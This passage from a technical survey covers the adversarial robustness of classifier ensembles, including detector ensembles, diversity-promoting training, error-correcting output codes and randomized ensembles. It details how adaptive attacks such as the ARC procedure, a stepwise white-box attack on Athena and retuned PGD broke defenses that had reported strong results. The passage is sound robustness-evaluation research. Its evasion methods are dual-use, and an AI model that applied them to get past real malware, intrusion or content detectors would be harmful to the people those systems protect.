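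The reported distortion, 2.50, is 81% above that of a single classifier. That percentage matches a comparison with 1.38, the figure for the undefended network in the feature-squeezing test. The attack in that test was untargeted and the network was different, so some of the increase probably comes from the greater difficulty of a targeted attack. Even so, the increase is modest. By the linear formula, fooling eleven orthogonal members at equal distances would take √11, or 3.3, times the distortion needed for one, so the specialists evidently shared much of their weakness.

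The defense was also weakest against the errors it was designed to catch. In 33 of the attacks, the random target was a class often confused with the original digit, and these attacks required an average distortion of only 1.86.

Abbasi and colleagues later argued that specialists do make white-box attacks harder. They report considerably lower attack success rates against specialists than against a single network or five ordinary ones. Their explanation is that the specialists' gradients lead toward different wrong classes, so a step along the average gradient makes the members disagree. This explanation applies to attacks that only lower the probability of the true class. The 2017 attack avoided the disagreement by choosing one target class and pushing every relevant member toward it.

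### Three unrelated detectors

The third ensemble guarded a CIFAR-10 classifier with three detectors, any of which could reject an image. Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network trained to distinguish original images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector is trained to make the same distinction but uses the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. Feinman and colleagues' detector uses the classifier's last hidden layer to estimate how close an input is to ordinary training data.

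The extra-class attack needed a distortion of 0.18, far below the usual budget of 0.5. He and colleagues report that this was only slightly more than it took to fool the strongest detector alone.

The researchers suspected that the attack was easier because adversarial examples that fooled one detector also tended to fool the others. To check, they built examples against each of the three detectors separately and tested them on the other two.

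| Examples built against | Fool Gong's detector | Fool Metzen's detector | Fool Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Nearly all the adversarial examples built against Gong's or Metzen's detector also fooled Feinman's, but only about a fifth of those built against Feinman's fooled either of the others. This is probably because Feinman's detector is much easier to fool. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so an example that barely gets past a weak detector usually won't get past a stronger one.

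An attacker who knew only Metzen's detector would have fooled all three detectors at least 43% of the time, since Gong's caught 49% of the examples built against Metzen's and Feinman's caught 8%. An attacker who knew only Feinman's would have fooled all three at most 18% of the time.

Transfer helps explain why the second and third detectors increased the required distortion so little. But a joint attack can succeed without transfer, as one did against Abdelnabi and Fritz's four models.

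### Members trained to disagree

*Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* takes a different approach. Its five networks have the same design, and they train together to agree on ordinary images and disagree on anything else. For an image x, a copy x̃ with random noise added, and members' probability lists p₁, …, p₅, the training minimizes

(average cross-entropy on x) + λ · (average of pᵢ(x̃) · pⱼ(x̃) over all pairs of members)

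The product in the second term is close to 1 when two members confidently predict the same class and 0 when their predictions don't overlap. Training penalizes agreement on noisy images even when the shared answer is correct. The trained system rejects an input when its members agree too little.

The paper gives each attack's detection rate and the classifier's accuracy on the images that the detector accepted. Multiplying the share accepted by the error rate among them gives the share of attacks that succeeded completely. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with full access to the networks:

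| Attack | Detected | Accepted and misclassified | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 68.1% | 30% | 2.3 |
| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest error | 42.6% | 35% | 0.03 |
| Repeated gradient steps, aimed at the classification only | 48.8% | 50% | 1.0 |
| The same, also aimed at agreement, with equal weights | 7.9% | 37% | 1.0 |
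| The same, with less weight on agreement | 27.1% | 49% | 1.0 |

Only the last two attacks targeted the detector as well as the classifier. They set off fewer alarms but also caused fewer errors, and even with better weights the attack did no better overall than the one that ignored the detector. A more carefully tuned attack might have done better, so 50% is a lower bound on the system's failure rate at this budget. DeepFool used roughly one seventeenth of the usual L2 budget but still succeeded on about a third of images.

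Training on random noise made the ensemble sensitive to it. The ensemble rejected 39% of CIFAR-10 images with harmless noise, compared with 4.6% of clean ones. It detected attacks less reliably because an attacker chooses a perturbation that makes the members err together, which random noise rarely does.

### Athena and the case for many members

In an earlier paper, He and colleagues concluded that ensembles of weak defenses are not strong. Meng, Su and colleagues replied in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* that those ensembles contained too few weak defenses, "less than 3" by their count. That count doesn't fit the specialist ensemble, in which eleven networks had to agree.

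Athena, an ensemble defense, had 72 members on MNIST. Each member changed the image in its own way, such as by rotating, shifting, blurring or compressing it, and passed the result to a network trained on images with the same change. Against attacks built for an undefended network, Athena usually did very well, in one case raising accuracy from 3% to 99%. But none of its five rules for combining the members' outputs kept accuracy above 50% against the strongest DeepFool examples.

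Meng and colleagues also tested a white-box attacker who knew every transformation, all 72 networks and the majority-vote rule. The attack worked as follows:

1. Pick a random member that the image does not yet fool.
2. Take one fast-gradient-sign step against that member, changing each pixel by up to 0.1.
3. Cross off every member that now gives a wrong answer.
4. Repeat until 65 members have erred or the distortion reaches a set limit.

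The attacker aimed for 65 members instead of a bare majority because an untargeted attack scatters the wrong votes among several labels, so the right label can still win with a minority of the votes. At the loosest limit, the attack reduced Athena's accuracy from 99.44% to 6%. Another attacker, who didn't know the combining rule and tried to fool all 72 members, reduced it to 16%.

Meng and colleagues counted this as a partial success for the defense. The white-box attack took about ten minutes per image, the distortion averaged 85% of the image's L2 norm, and an existing detector caught 89.8% of the altered images.

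The distortion reflects the attack's large steps more than Athena's robustness. A step that changes all 784 pixels by 0.1 produces an L2 distortion of 2.8, about 30% of a typical digit's L2 norm, so three steps are enough to reach 85%. A single step already exceeds the 2.50 that He and colleagues needed to fool all the relevant specialists. An attack with smaller steps might have beaten Athena with much less distortion. The detector was Feinman's, the easiest of the three to fool in the 2017 transfer test, and the attack was not designed to evade it.

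*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the paper, repeated the attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 22 members and steps of 0.01. With distortion limited to 27.5% of the image's length, 71.8% of the altered images fooled the majority vote, and each fooled 18 members on average. With a limit of 5%, 7.4% fooled the vote.

A comparison with the same paper's static tests suggests that this attack was weak too. A typical CIFAR-100 image has an L2 length of about 30, so the 5% limit allows a distortion of about 1.5. In a static test, repeated gradient steps against an undefended network changed each pixel by at most 0.01, an L2 distortion of at most 0.55. Athena, averaging its members' logits, misclassified 42% of those images. The two tests used different combining rules, but an attacker who knows the defense can always use the static attack,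 so a full-knowledge attack should not do so much less damage when allowed nearly three times the distortion.

Meng and colleagues also tried expectation over transformation, which averaged gradients over random rotations, shifts and added noise. The attack succeeded more often as the attacker gained access to more ensemble members, without needing larger perturbations. But it sampled only those three kinds of transformation, while the members used many others.

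### Detectors for malware, intrusions and spam

Attackers face different limits outside image classification. For example, a modified malware file must still run and do its damage. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested ensembles under such limits, using 12 detectors, 15 attacks and five datasets of network traffic, malware and spam. The ensembles included some made of decision trees, some of neural networks and some of both. Some attacks used no gradients, which suits models and data that change in discrete steps.

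The adaptive attacker combined several attack methods, or perturbations built on several models, and adjusted the combination to the defense. Zhang and colleagues found that neither ordinary ensembles nor existing forms of adversarial training against several attacks reliably improved robustness. Their own version of adversarial training, which uses an automated search to set each attack's weight during training, did resist the adaptive attacks. The improvement therefore came from what the members learned rather than from a stricter rule for combining their answers.

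## Did training members to differ make ensembles robust?

Separately trained networks often share weaknesses, so from 2019 onward several research teams tried to train ensemble members to differ. These ensembles did well in their designers' own tests. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked three of them and cut the robust accuracy of each to 5% or less. Later ensembles have done better, usually with adversarial training.

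### Six ways to make members differ

Adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP) changes how the members spread probability among the wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted every member to favor the true class but to disagree about the alternatives, so that attacks would transfer less easily. For each training image, ADP removes the true class from every member's list of probabilities and scales what remains to length 1. With these scaled lists as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

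ED = det(MᵀM)

This is the squared volume that the lists span. It equals 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when two of them are identical. Suppose two members both give the true class 0.7. If one puts the remaining 0.3 on "dog" and the other puts it on "truck", ED is 1. If both split it evenly between "dog" and "truck", ED is 0. Training minimizes

Σₖ (cross-entropy of member k) − α · H(average prediction) − β · log ED

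where H is entropy, which rises as the probabilities become more even. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term achieves nothing without the entropy term. ED depends only on the angles between the lists, so the members could give the true class a probability of almost 1 and still be perfectly diverse in the tiny remainder. Both terms apply only to predictions on the training images and don't directly control how those predictions change when an attacker alters an image.

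Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty on high cosines between members' gradients is called the gradient alignment loss (GAL). The highest cosine alone would be slow to train on because a maximum isn't smooth, so they used an approximation that includes every pair of members:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇Jₐ, ∇J_b)), summed over all pairs a < b

GAL was designed to resist attackers who can't see the members' weights. The simulated attacker trained five substitute networks on the same data and transferred attacks from them to the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.03, the strongest transferred attack reduced an ordinary ensemble of five networks to 8.6% accuracy, but left the GAL ensemble at 50.0%. GAL lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about five points. In *PARL*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021) extended the idea by also separating the gradients of the hidden layers. They too emphasize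 robustness to transferred attacks.

Yang, Li and colleagues based TRS on their bounds on transfer. TRS penalizes aligned gradients. It also penalizes large gradients, which makes the members smoother.

DVERGE targets non-robust features, patterns that help predict a label but can change under a small perturbation. It alters an image slightly so that one member's inner layers respond as they would to a different image. The other members then learn to give the altered image its original label. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, describe the aim as making each member robust to the other members' weaknesses.

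Error-correcting output codes give the members different tasks. In a 2019 defense by Verma and Swami, each class has its own string of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one position in the string. One member might separate cats, ships and frogs from the other seven classes. The system returns the class whose string is closest to the members' combined answer. If any two strings differ in at least θ positions, the system can tolerate ⌊(θ − 1)/2⌋ wrong members, so a minimum distance of 8 allows three errors.

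EMPIR varies the numerical precision of its members. For CIFAR-10, it takes a majority vote of three networks. One has full precision, one has four-bit weights and two-bit activations (the values passed between layers), and one uses two bits for both.

### What the 2020 attacks changed

Tramèr and colleagues started from the ADP designers' code and pretrained networks. They used CIFAR-10 and an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Each row of the table adds a change to the attack in the row above.

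| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated runs of that attack | 0% |

ADP does not seem to hide the gradient, and the original attacks had stopped too early. They took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. One step the other way left it at most 80% of the way there.

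The original evaluation included many attacks, but three of the main ones were close variants of PGD and tended to fail on the same images. The attack that finally broke the defense, by Brendel and Bethge, instead starts from a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary toward the original image.

The original results also contained warning signs. At a budget of 0.02, ADP appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, by 30.4% to 27.8%. PGD, which starts from a random point near the image, also tended to do worse than the same attack started from the unaltered image, although a random start usually helps.

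The output-code ensemble had a numerical problem. Its implementation passed each member's output through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, then took a logarithm and applied a softmax. The attack's cross-entropy loss added another logarithm. When a member is very confident, its sigmoid output can round to exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient through it vanishes. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, ran every attack from five random starting points, and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the ensemble at any step. This brought accuracy below 5%.

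Verma and Swami had argued that gradient masking wasn't responsible for their results, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. But accuracy was still almost 40% at a budget of 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image the same gray, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The attacks must have missed adversarial examples that existed.

EMPIR, a majority-vote ensemble, fell to 1.5% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues attacked its members' average probabilities. Their attack took 100 PGD steps with a budget of 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% after 40 steps with a budget of 0.1. A larger budget cannot raise true accuracy, so EMPIR's true accuracy at 0.1 was also at most 1.5%. The original code already used a stand-in for the low-precision layers, which could otherwise have blocked the gradient. The original result was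 more likely too high because the attack ran for too few steps or used a poorly suited loss, although Tramèr and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

### Output codes with separate members

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, suspected that the original output codes also had a design flaw. To save computation, Verma and Swami had groups of four ensemble members share their early layers. Philippon and Gagné built ensembles with and without this sharing. They ran attacks modeled on those of Tramèr and colleagues, with 200 PGD steps, a margin loss and versions that bypassed any operation likely to mask the gradient. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most successful attack of each type.

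| Members | Shared early layers | L∞ budget of 0.031 | L2 budget of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary classifiers, averaged | None | About 0% | About 0% |
| 16 with output codes | Groups of four | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 16 with output codes | Groups of two | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| 16 with output codes | None | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| 32 with output codes | None | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| 64 with output codes | None | 23.6% | 16.3% |

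Sharing layers among members nearly eliminated the benefit. The 16-member code has a minimum distance of 8, so four wrong members can cause an error. When four members share their early layers, a perturbation that disrupts those layers may flip all four answers.

Longer codes did not help, although a 64-member code can tolerate 15 errors and a 16-member code only three. Philippon and Gagné attribute this to the members of longer codes having more similar tasks. In the 16-member code, any two members group at least three of the ten classes differently, but in the 64-member code, two members can differ on only one class. Members with nearly the same task are likely to make the same mistakes, which makes the extra error tolerance less useful.

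These results are more credible than the 2019 ones because accuracy fell to about 0% when the budget reached 0.08. They are still upper bounds, because each figure comes from a single attack. Counting an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeded would probably give lower accuracy.

Adversarial training increased the 16-member ensemble's accuracy further, but the gain depended on which adversarial examples the members trained on. When each member trained on examples made against itself, robust accuracy rose to 41.6% or 44.2%, depending on the number of attack steps used in training. When all members trained on examples made against the whole ensemble, it reached only 34% to 36%. An attack on the whole ensemble needs to fool only about four of the 16 members, so the others may learn little from its examples. Philippon and Gagné did not compare the ensemble with a standalone adversarially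 trained network, so it is unclear how much of the 44% depends on having an ensemble.

*Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports the opposite result for very small ensembles of ordinary classifiers. Adversarially training the ensemble as a single model worked better than combining models that were adversarially trained separately. The two findings may be compatible, because with only two members, an attack on the members' average output often has to affect both, so both learn from the resulting examples.

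### ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS under AutoAttack

Deng and Mu compared these methods using ensembles of eight small ResNet-20 networks. They tested each ensemble with two combining rules, one that averages the members' probabilities and one that gives each class the highest probability any member assigns to it. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered images (averaging) | AutoAttack, averaging | AutoAttack, highest probability |
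|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| ADP | 82.1% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| GAL | 80.9% | 36.8% | 9.3% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| ADP with iGAT | 85.0% | 40.4% | 29.8% |

The ADP networks that scored 35.5% in 2023 can't be the same ones that fell to 0% at a smaller budget in 2020, unless AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples. Most likely, the 2023 ensemble used adversarial training, which Pang and colleagues had presented as compatible with ADP. If so, much of its robustness may come from adversarial training rather than diversity.

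TRS did worst, although it has the most developed theory. Its upper bound depends on the highest cosine and the greatest curvature at any input, but training can reduce these only near the training images. An attacker can look for inputs where the penalties had little effect.

GAL's accuracy fell from 36.8% under averaging to 9.3% under the highest-probability rule, where one confidently wrong member can decide the answer. This suggests that GAL's members are easy to fool individually and that averaging had hidden this weakness. DVERGE lost only four points, so its members are probably more robust on their own.

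The RobustBench leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 ranking uses the same budget. In 2024, single adversarially trained networks led that ranking with robust accuracy above 70%, about 30 points more than the best ensemble in the table. This gap is weak evidence about ensembles as such, because the leading networks had hundreds of millions of parameters and trained on millions of extra synthetic images, whereas eight ResNet-20 networks have about two million parameters in total.

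The last row of the table adds iGAT, Deng and Mu's own method. It generates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and trains a single member on each one. The member is chosen at random, but members that already give the true class a high probability are more likely to be chosen. With eight members, the one that gives the highest probability receives the example about half the time. iGAT also adds a loss term that penalizes the most confident prediction by any member when the ensemble is wrong.

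iGAT raised ADP's accuracy under AutoAttack by almost five points, but DVERGE's by only 0.3. In a separate test with PGD, ADP reached 46.3% with the full method. Assigning examples completely at random gave 42.6%, and favoring the weakest members gave 41.3%. This fits Philippon and Gagné's finding that members learn little from examples poorly matched to them, although here the best match is a member that nearly gets the example right.

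Deng and Mu also proved that, under certain conditions, the average of two networks makes fewer errors on "ambiguous pairs", in expectation, than one network does. An ambiguous pair is two examples with different labels that lie very close together. Adversarial training smooths a network's loss, which makes such pairs harder to tell apart. The theorem assumes that the loss has limited curvature and that the networks are reasonably good at these pairs. With a probability of at least 42.5%, each network must classify one example correctly with high confidence and wrongly give the other the same label with lower confidence.

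Averaging helps because networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose that, given an image of a cat, one network assigns 0.55 to "dog" and 0.45 to "cat", while the other assigns 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog". The average for "cat" is 0.625, so the ensemble is right. But an attacker can search for a perturbation that makes the wrong network more confident than the right one. The theorem covers fixed examples and not the worst perturbation of each, so it helps explain how an ensemble can recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but not why it would withstand an adaptive attack.

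### Margin boosting and the single larger network

Boosting builds an ensemble one member at a time and makes each new member concentrate on cases that the existing ones handle badly. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* applies this to adversarial examples. The ensemble is a weighted vote Q, and h_Q(x)ₖ is the share of the vote that class k receives. The method looks for the weights that give the largest worst-case lead for the true class:

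max over Q of min over (x, y), y′ ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of h_Q(x + δ)ᵧ − h_Q(x + δ)ᵧ′

The minimum covers every training image, every wrong label and every allowed perturbation. If it is positive, no allowed perturbation of a training image can fool the ensemble.

The paper proves that its boosting method can guarantee perfect robust accuracy on the training set if the available classifiers meet one condition. For any weights an attacker assigns to the combinations of image, wrong label and perturbation, at least one classifier must choose the true label more often than the wrong one, by at least a fixed amount τ. No other boosting method can guarantee the same result under a weaker condition.

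A small example shows how weak the condition is. It has one image, two classes and three allowed perturbations, and each of three classifiers fails on a different perturbation. An attacker can fool each classifier individually. But however the attacker weights the perturbations, at least one classifier is right on at least two-thirds of the total weight. Each perturbation fools only one classifier, so a majority vote is right on all three. An earlier boosting framework by Abernethy and colleagues doesn't guarantee this result, because it needs classifiers that stay correct on some images under every perturbation.

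The guarantee covers only training images and assumes that each round of boosting can find a suitable new member. For neural networks, finding one is itself a hard adversarial training problem. The paper reports that its neural-network version outperformed both earlier ensembles and large networks trained as a single model. It also introduces a loss function that improved existing adversarial training methods, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from the loss.

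A five-member ensemble takes about five times as much computation as one member, and a designer could instead use that computation for a single larger network. The available comparisons do not settle whether that would work as well. *Strength in Numbers* found that extra parameters improved robustness more in an ensemble of smaller models than in one larger model. This result favors ensembles, but two systems with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation.

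*Ensemble-in-One* (2021) provides contrary evidence. It builds one network with several parallel paths in each layer, treats randomly chosen routes through them as the members of an ensemble, and keeps only one route after training. That single network was more robust than ensembles of eight networks trained with earlier methods, and it takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network. Training members to differ may therefore be useful even if only one is kept, although the earlier ensembles were not very robust.

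### Two ensembles from 2026

*E-SMAD* trains three student networks to imitate one teacher. Before each student trains on the teacher's outputs, the method divides the teacher's logit for each class by a number called a temperature. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. The true class always gets the lowest temperature, and the method assigns the other temperatures to the wrong classes in a different random order for each student, so the students learn different relationships between classes.

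The evaluation gave the attacker full access to the networks but used only four standard attacks, none of them adapted to the defense. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.1. Each step was a tenth of the budget, the same schedule that had produced misleading results in the ADP evaluation. The table shows the attacks' success rates against the version trained at the highest temperatures, from 20 to 29.

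| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 1.1% | 34.9% |
| Repeated steps from the original image | 1.8% | 40.5% |
| PGD, from a random starting point | 1.9% | 88.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 30.9% | 100% |

The second and third attacks use the same budget, step size and number of steps, so the random start alone more than doubled the success rate on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. High training temperatures are a plausible cause. The students train at temperatures of 20 or more but predict without them, which can make the logits very large and the cross-entropy gradient very small. Tramèr and colleagues note that simply dividing the logits by a large constant breaks an older distillation defense that had a similar effect. The E-SMAD evaluation did not include that attack.

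The Carlini-Wagner result on MNIST is also suspicious. The listed settings don't limit the size of the perturbation, and without a limit a working attack should eventually succeed on every image. This one succeeded only 30.9% of the time, so it probably stopped too soon. On CIFAR-10, the PGD budget of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, so the test doesn't show how robust E-SMAD is at the usual budget.

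AR-NIDS, an ensemble for detecting network intrusions, was tested against a weaker attacker. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* generated adversarial traffic with eight attack methods against a separate neural network, then tested whether it also got past the ensemble. No attack used the ensemble's outputs or structure. The attacks also altered numerical summaries of the traffic rather than the packets themselves, so some altered records might not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

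More than half of the attacks got past the study's ordinary ensembles. AR-NIDS, an ensemble of many decision-tree models of the same type, reduced the average success rate to 0.03. All of its models are trained to classify traffic as normal, attack or adversarial. Against individual models trained on the same adversarial examples, the average success rate was 0.25, so adversarial training accounts for much of the improvement.

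The researchers trained and tested AR-NIDS on examples from the same eight attacks, built against the same separate network. A second classifier identified the attack behind each example with 97% accuracy, so the attacks evidently left recognizable traces. The ensemble may have learned to detect those traces, and an attacker who knew about the defense could try to avoid leaving them.

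## Does answering with a randomly chosen member help?

A randomized ensemble answers each query with one member drawn at random, and the attacker has to choose an image before the draw. If no single perturbation fools every member, some draws still give the right answer. The method also takes little compute, because the system runs only one network per query. However, the system can't compare members' answers, so it can't use disagreement as a sign of attack.

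### The game-theoretic argument

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives a small example. Half of all inputs lie at 0 on a line and belong to class A. The other half belong to class B and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers B only to the left of −½, and another only to the right of ½. Either classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, because the attacker can push the A inputs into the region where it answers B and move the B inputs to 0, where it answers A.

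If the system picks one of the two classifiers at random with equal probability, the attacker has to push each A input either left or right, and each direction fools only one of them. The risk on A inputs therefore falls to ½, and the overall risk falls to ¾.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argued that this holds much more generally. Like Perdomo and Singer, they treated classification under attack as a zero-sum game between defender and attacker. They proved that the game has no equilibrium if both sides make fixed choices, because once the defender adapts to the best attack, a different attack becomes the best. They also proved that for any fixed classifier, the defender does better by mixing it with a second classifier that is the best response to the attack on the first.

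Both theorems assume a penalty for altering inputs. The attacker maximizes the error rate minus λ times this penalty, which is either the share of inputs altered or the average size of the changes. Suppose the penalty is the share of inputs altered, λ is 0.2, and the system picks the first classifier with probability 0.9. Altering an input to fool only the second classifier adds 0.1 to its expected error but incurs a penalty of 0.2, so this attacker leaves the input alone. The theorem requires the first classifier's probability to exceed 1 − λ, which ensures that the penalty for such attacks exceeds the added error. Adversarial risk as usually defined includes no penalty, and an attacker limited only by a perturbation budget would alter the input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that randomizing reduces ordinary adversarial risk.

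Pinot and colleagues also assumed that the attacker doesn't randomize, but this matters less. Meunier and colleagues showed that against any fixed mixture of classifiers, some attack without randomness is as effective as any randomized one. Meunier and colleagues also dropped the penalty and proved that the lowest risk a defender can guarantee by mixing classifiers equals the highest risk an attacker can guarantee by mixing perturbations. The game with randomization therefore has at least approximate equilibria, but the result doesn't establish how much lower the risk is than for the best fixed classifier.

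For neural networks, Pinot and colleagues proposed boosted adversarial training (BAT). It trains one network adversarially, then trains a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. In their main test, the system answered with the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031, they reported 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered images was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network.

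### How the expected loss misleads an attacker

The BAT evaluation used an adaptive attack that ran PGD for 100 steps with the exact probabilities of the two members instead of sampling. But the attack still maximized a smooth loss, and the perturbation that raises the average loss most may not fool any member.

In a simple example, the system picks one of two linear members with equal probability. Each member has a unit weight vector and a margin of 1, and the directions in which their scores fall fastest are 120° apart. The attack has an L2 budget of 1.05 and maximizes the average logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is a member's remaining margin.

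| Direction of the perturbation | Margin left, member 1 | Margin left, member 2 | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.484 | 100% |
| Straight at member 1 | −0.05 | 1.525 | 0.458 | 50% |

The halfway direction has the highest average loss but fools neither member. Aiming at one member fools that member and halves the expected accuracy. This is the attacker's best possible result, because fooling both would take a perturbation of length 2. The average loss falls steadily as the direction turns away from the halfway point, so restarting the search from somewhere else just returns to the halfway direction.

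*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* proves that this can happen with any number of binary linear members. The gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' weight vectors, so each PGD step is the same as a step against an "auxiliary" classifier built from that sum, which may not be in the ensemble. If two equally weighted members have opposite vectors and equal margins, the sum is zero and the attack never leaves the original image, even if an attack on either member alone could easily succeed. Training that pushes members' gradients apart can therefore raise measured robustness by weakening the attack.

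The scale of the scores also matters. If both members in the example multiplied their scores by ten, their classifications would stay the same, but the average loss would be highest almost exactly in the direction of one member. Gradient ascent on the expected loss can therefore work well against some randomized ensembles, but its failure is only weak evidence that an ensemble is robust.

### ARC: attacking one member at a time

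The same paper introduces an attack called ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It measures progress by the ensemble's expected accuracy, which it can compute exactly by adding up the probabilities of the members that are still right. For binary linear members and an L2 budget ε, it works as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation, and order the members from most to least likely to answer.
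2. For the next member, find the direction g that fools it with the smallest change, and the distance ζ to its decision boundary.
3. Add β times g to the current perturbation, and rescale the result to length ε. If ζ is less than ε, choose β just large enough to guarantee that the result fools this member.
4. Keep the result if the expected accuracy is no higher than before. Otherwise go back to the previous perturbation.
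5. Continue until every member has had one turn.

In the 120° example, the first turn fools member 1 and reduces expected accuracy to 50%. The second turn finds a perturbation that fools member 2 instead, so accuracy stays at 50%.

The paper calls an attack consistent if it always finds a perturbation that lowers the expected accuracy when all members classify the input correctly and some allowed perturbation fools at least one of them. For binary linear members, ARC is consistent, but PGD on the expected loss is not. ARC is consistent because when it reaches a member that the attacker can fool, it builds a perturbation that does so. It keeps this perturbation unless it already has a more damaging one, and later steps never raise the accuracy.

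A consistent attack may not find the most damaging perturbation. Suppose two equally likely members have orthogonal vectors and margins of 1, and the budget is 1.5. A perturbation of length 1.41 halfway between their directions fools both. The linear version of ARC targets each member in turn and ends with a perturbation that fools only one, while gradient ascent on the expected logistic loss finds the perturbation that fools both. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks on each image and keep the more damaging result. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) describes two properties that an attack on a randomized ensemble should have, effectiveness and maximality, and shows that existing attacks don't have both. It proposes a "lattice climber" attack with guarantees for binary linear members.

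Neural networks aren't linear, so ARC approximates each member as linear near the current image and moves the image toward that member's nearest class boundary. It takes small steps, goes through all the members at each step, and brings the image back within the budget whenever it goes over. For datasets with many classes, checking only four boundaries per member made the attack more than 14 times faster without losing accuracy.

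### What ARC did to BAT and DVERGE

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* rebuilt BAT with several network designs and datasets. In each case, the first member, an adversarially trained network, also served as the single-network baseline. The table shows robust accuracy under an L∞ budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

| Dataset and network | First member alone | BAT, PGD on expected loss | BAT, ARC |
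|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

BAT appeared to add at least ten points of robust accuracy in every row, but under ARC it did worse than its first member alone. Always using the first member gave the highest robust accuracy. The attack in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* had also reduced BAT's robust accuracy below that of a single adversarially trained model.

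A simple calculation could have shown that the 61.1% figure overstated the system's robustness. The system used the first member about 90% of the time, and PGD against that member alone reduced its accuracy to 45.7%. On the same altered images, the ensemble's accuracy would be about 51% (0.9 × 45.7% + 10%) even if the second member classified every image correctly. The expected-loss attack was therefore weaker than an attack that ignored the second member.

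The ARC result also shows that the second member, which has almost no robustness of its own, contributed little. The ensemble's accuracy would be about 46.5% if the attacker could never fool both members at once, and about 41.1% if it could do so on every image where it can fool the first. The measured accuracy was 40.7%, so the attacker could evidently fool both at once on nearly all of those images.

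Running PGD on the expected loss from random starting points made the attack slightly weaker. For ResNet-20, accuracy under attack rose from 61.1% to 62.8% with one random start and to 63.0% with ten. Extra restarts can only raise the expected loss, yet accuracy rose too, so the expected loss was the wrong objective for the attack.

The paper also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, each with a one-third chance of answering. Each network was about 87% accurate on examples built against the others but 0% accurate on examples built against itself, so examples built against just one network would have left the ensemble about 58% accurate. At 8/255, expected accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.9% under ARC. At 14.9%, an average of about 0.45 of the three networks classified each image correctly, so ARC must have fooled at least two networks at once on most images.

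### When randomizing beats the better member

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag, who had earlier developed ARC, work out when randomizing can help. For two members, picked with probabilities α₁ and α₂, they sort every input into one of five types.

| What the attacker can do within the budget | Share of inputs | Expected error |
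|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both at once | p₁ | The larger of α₁ and α₂ |
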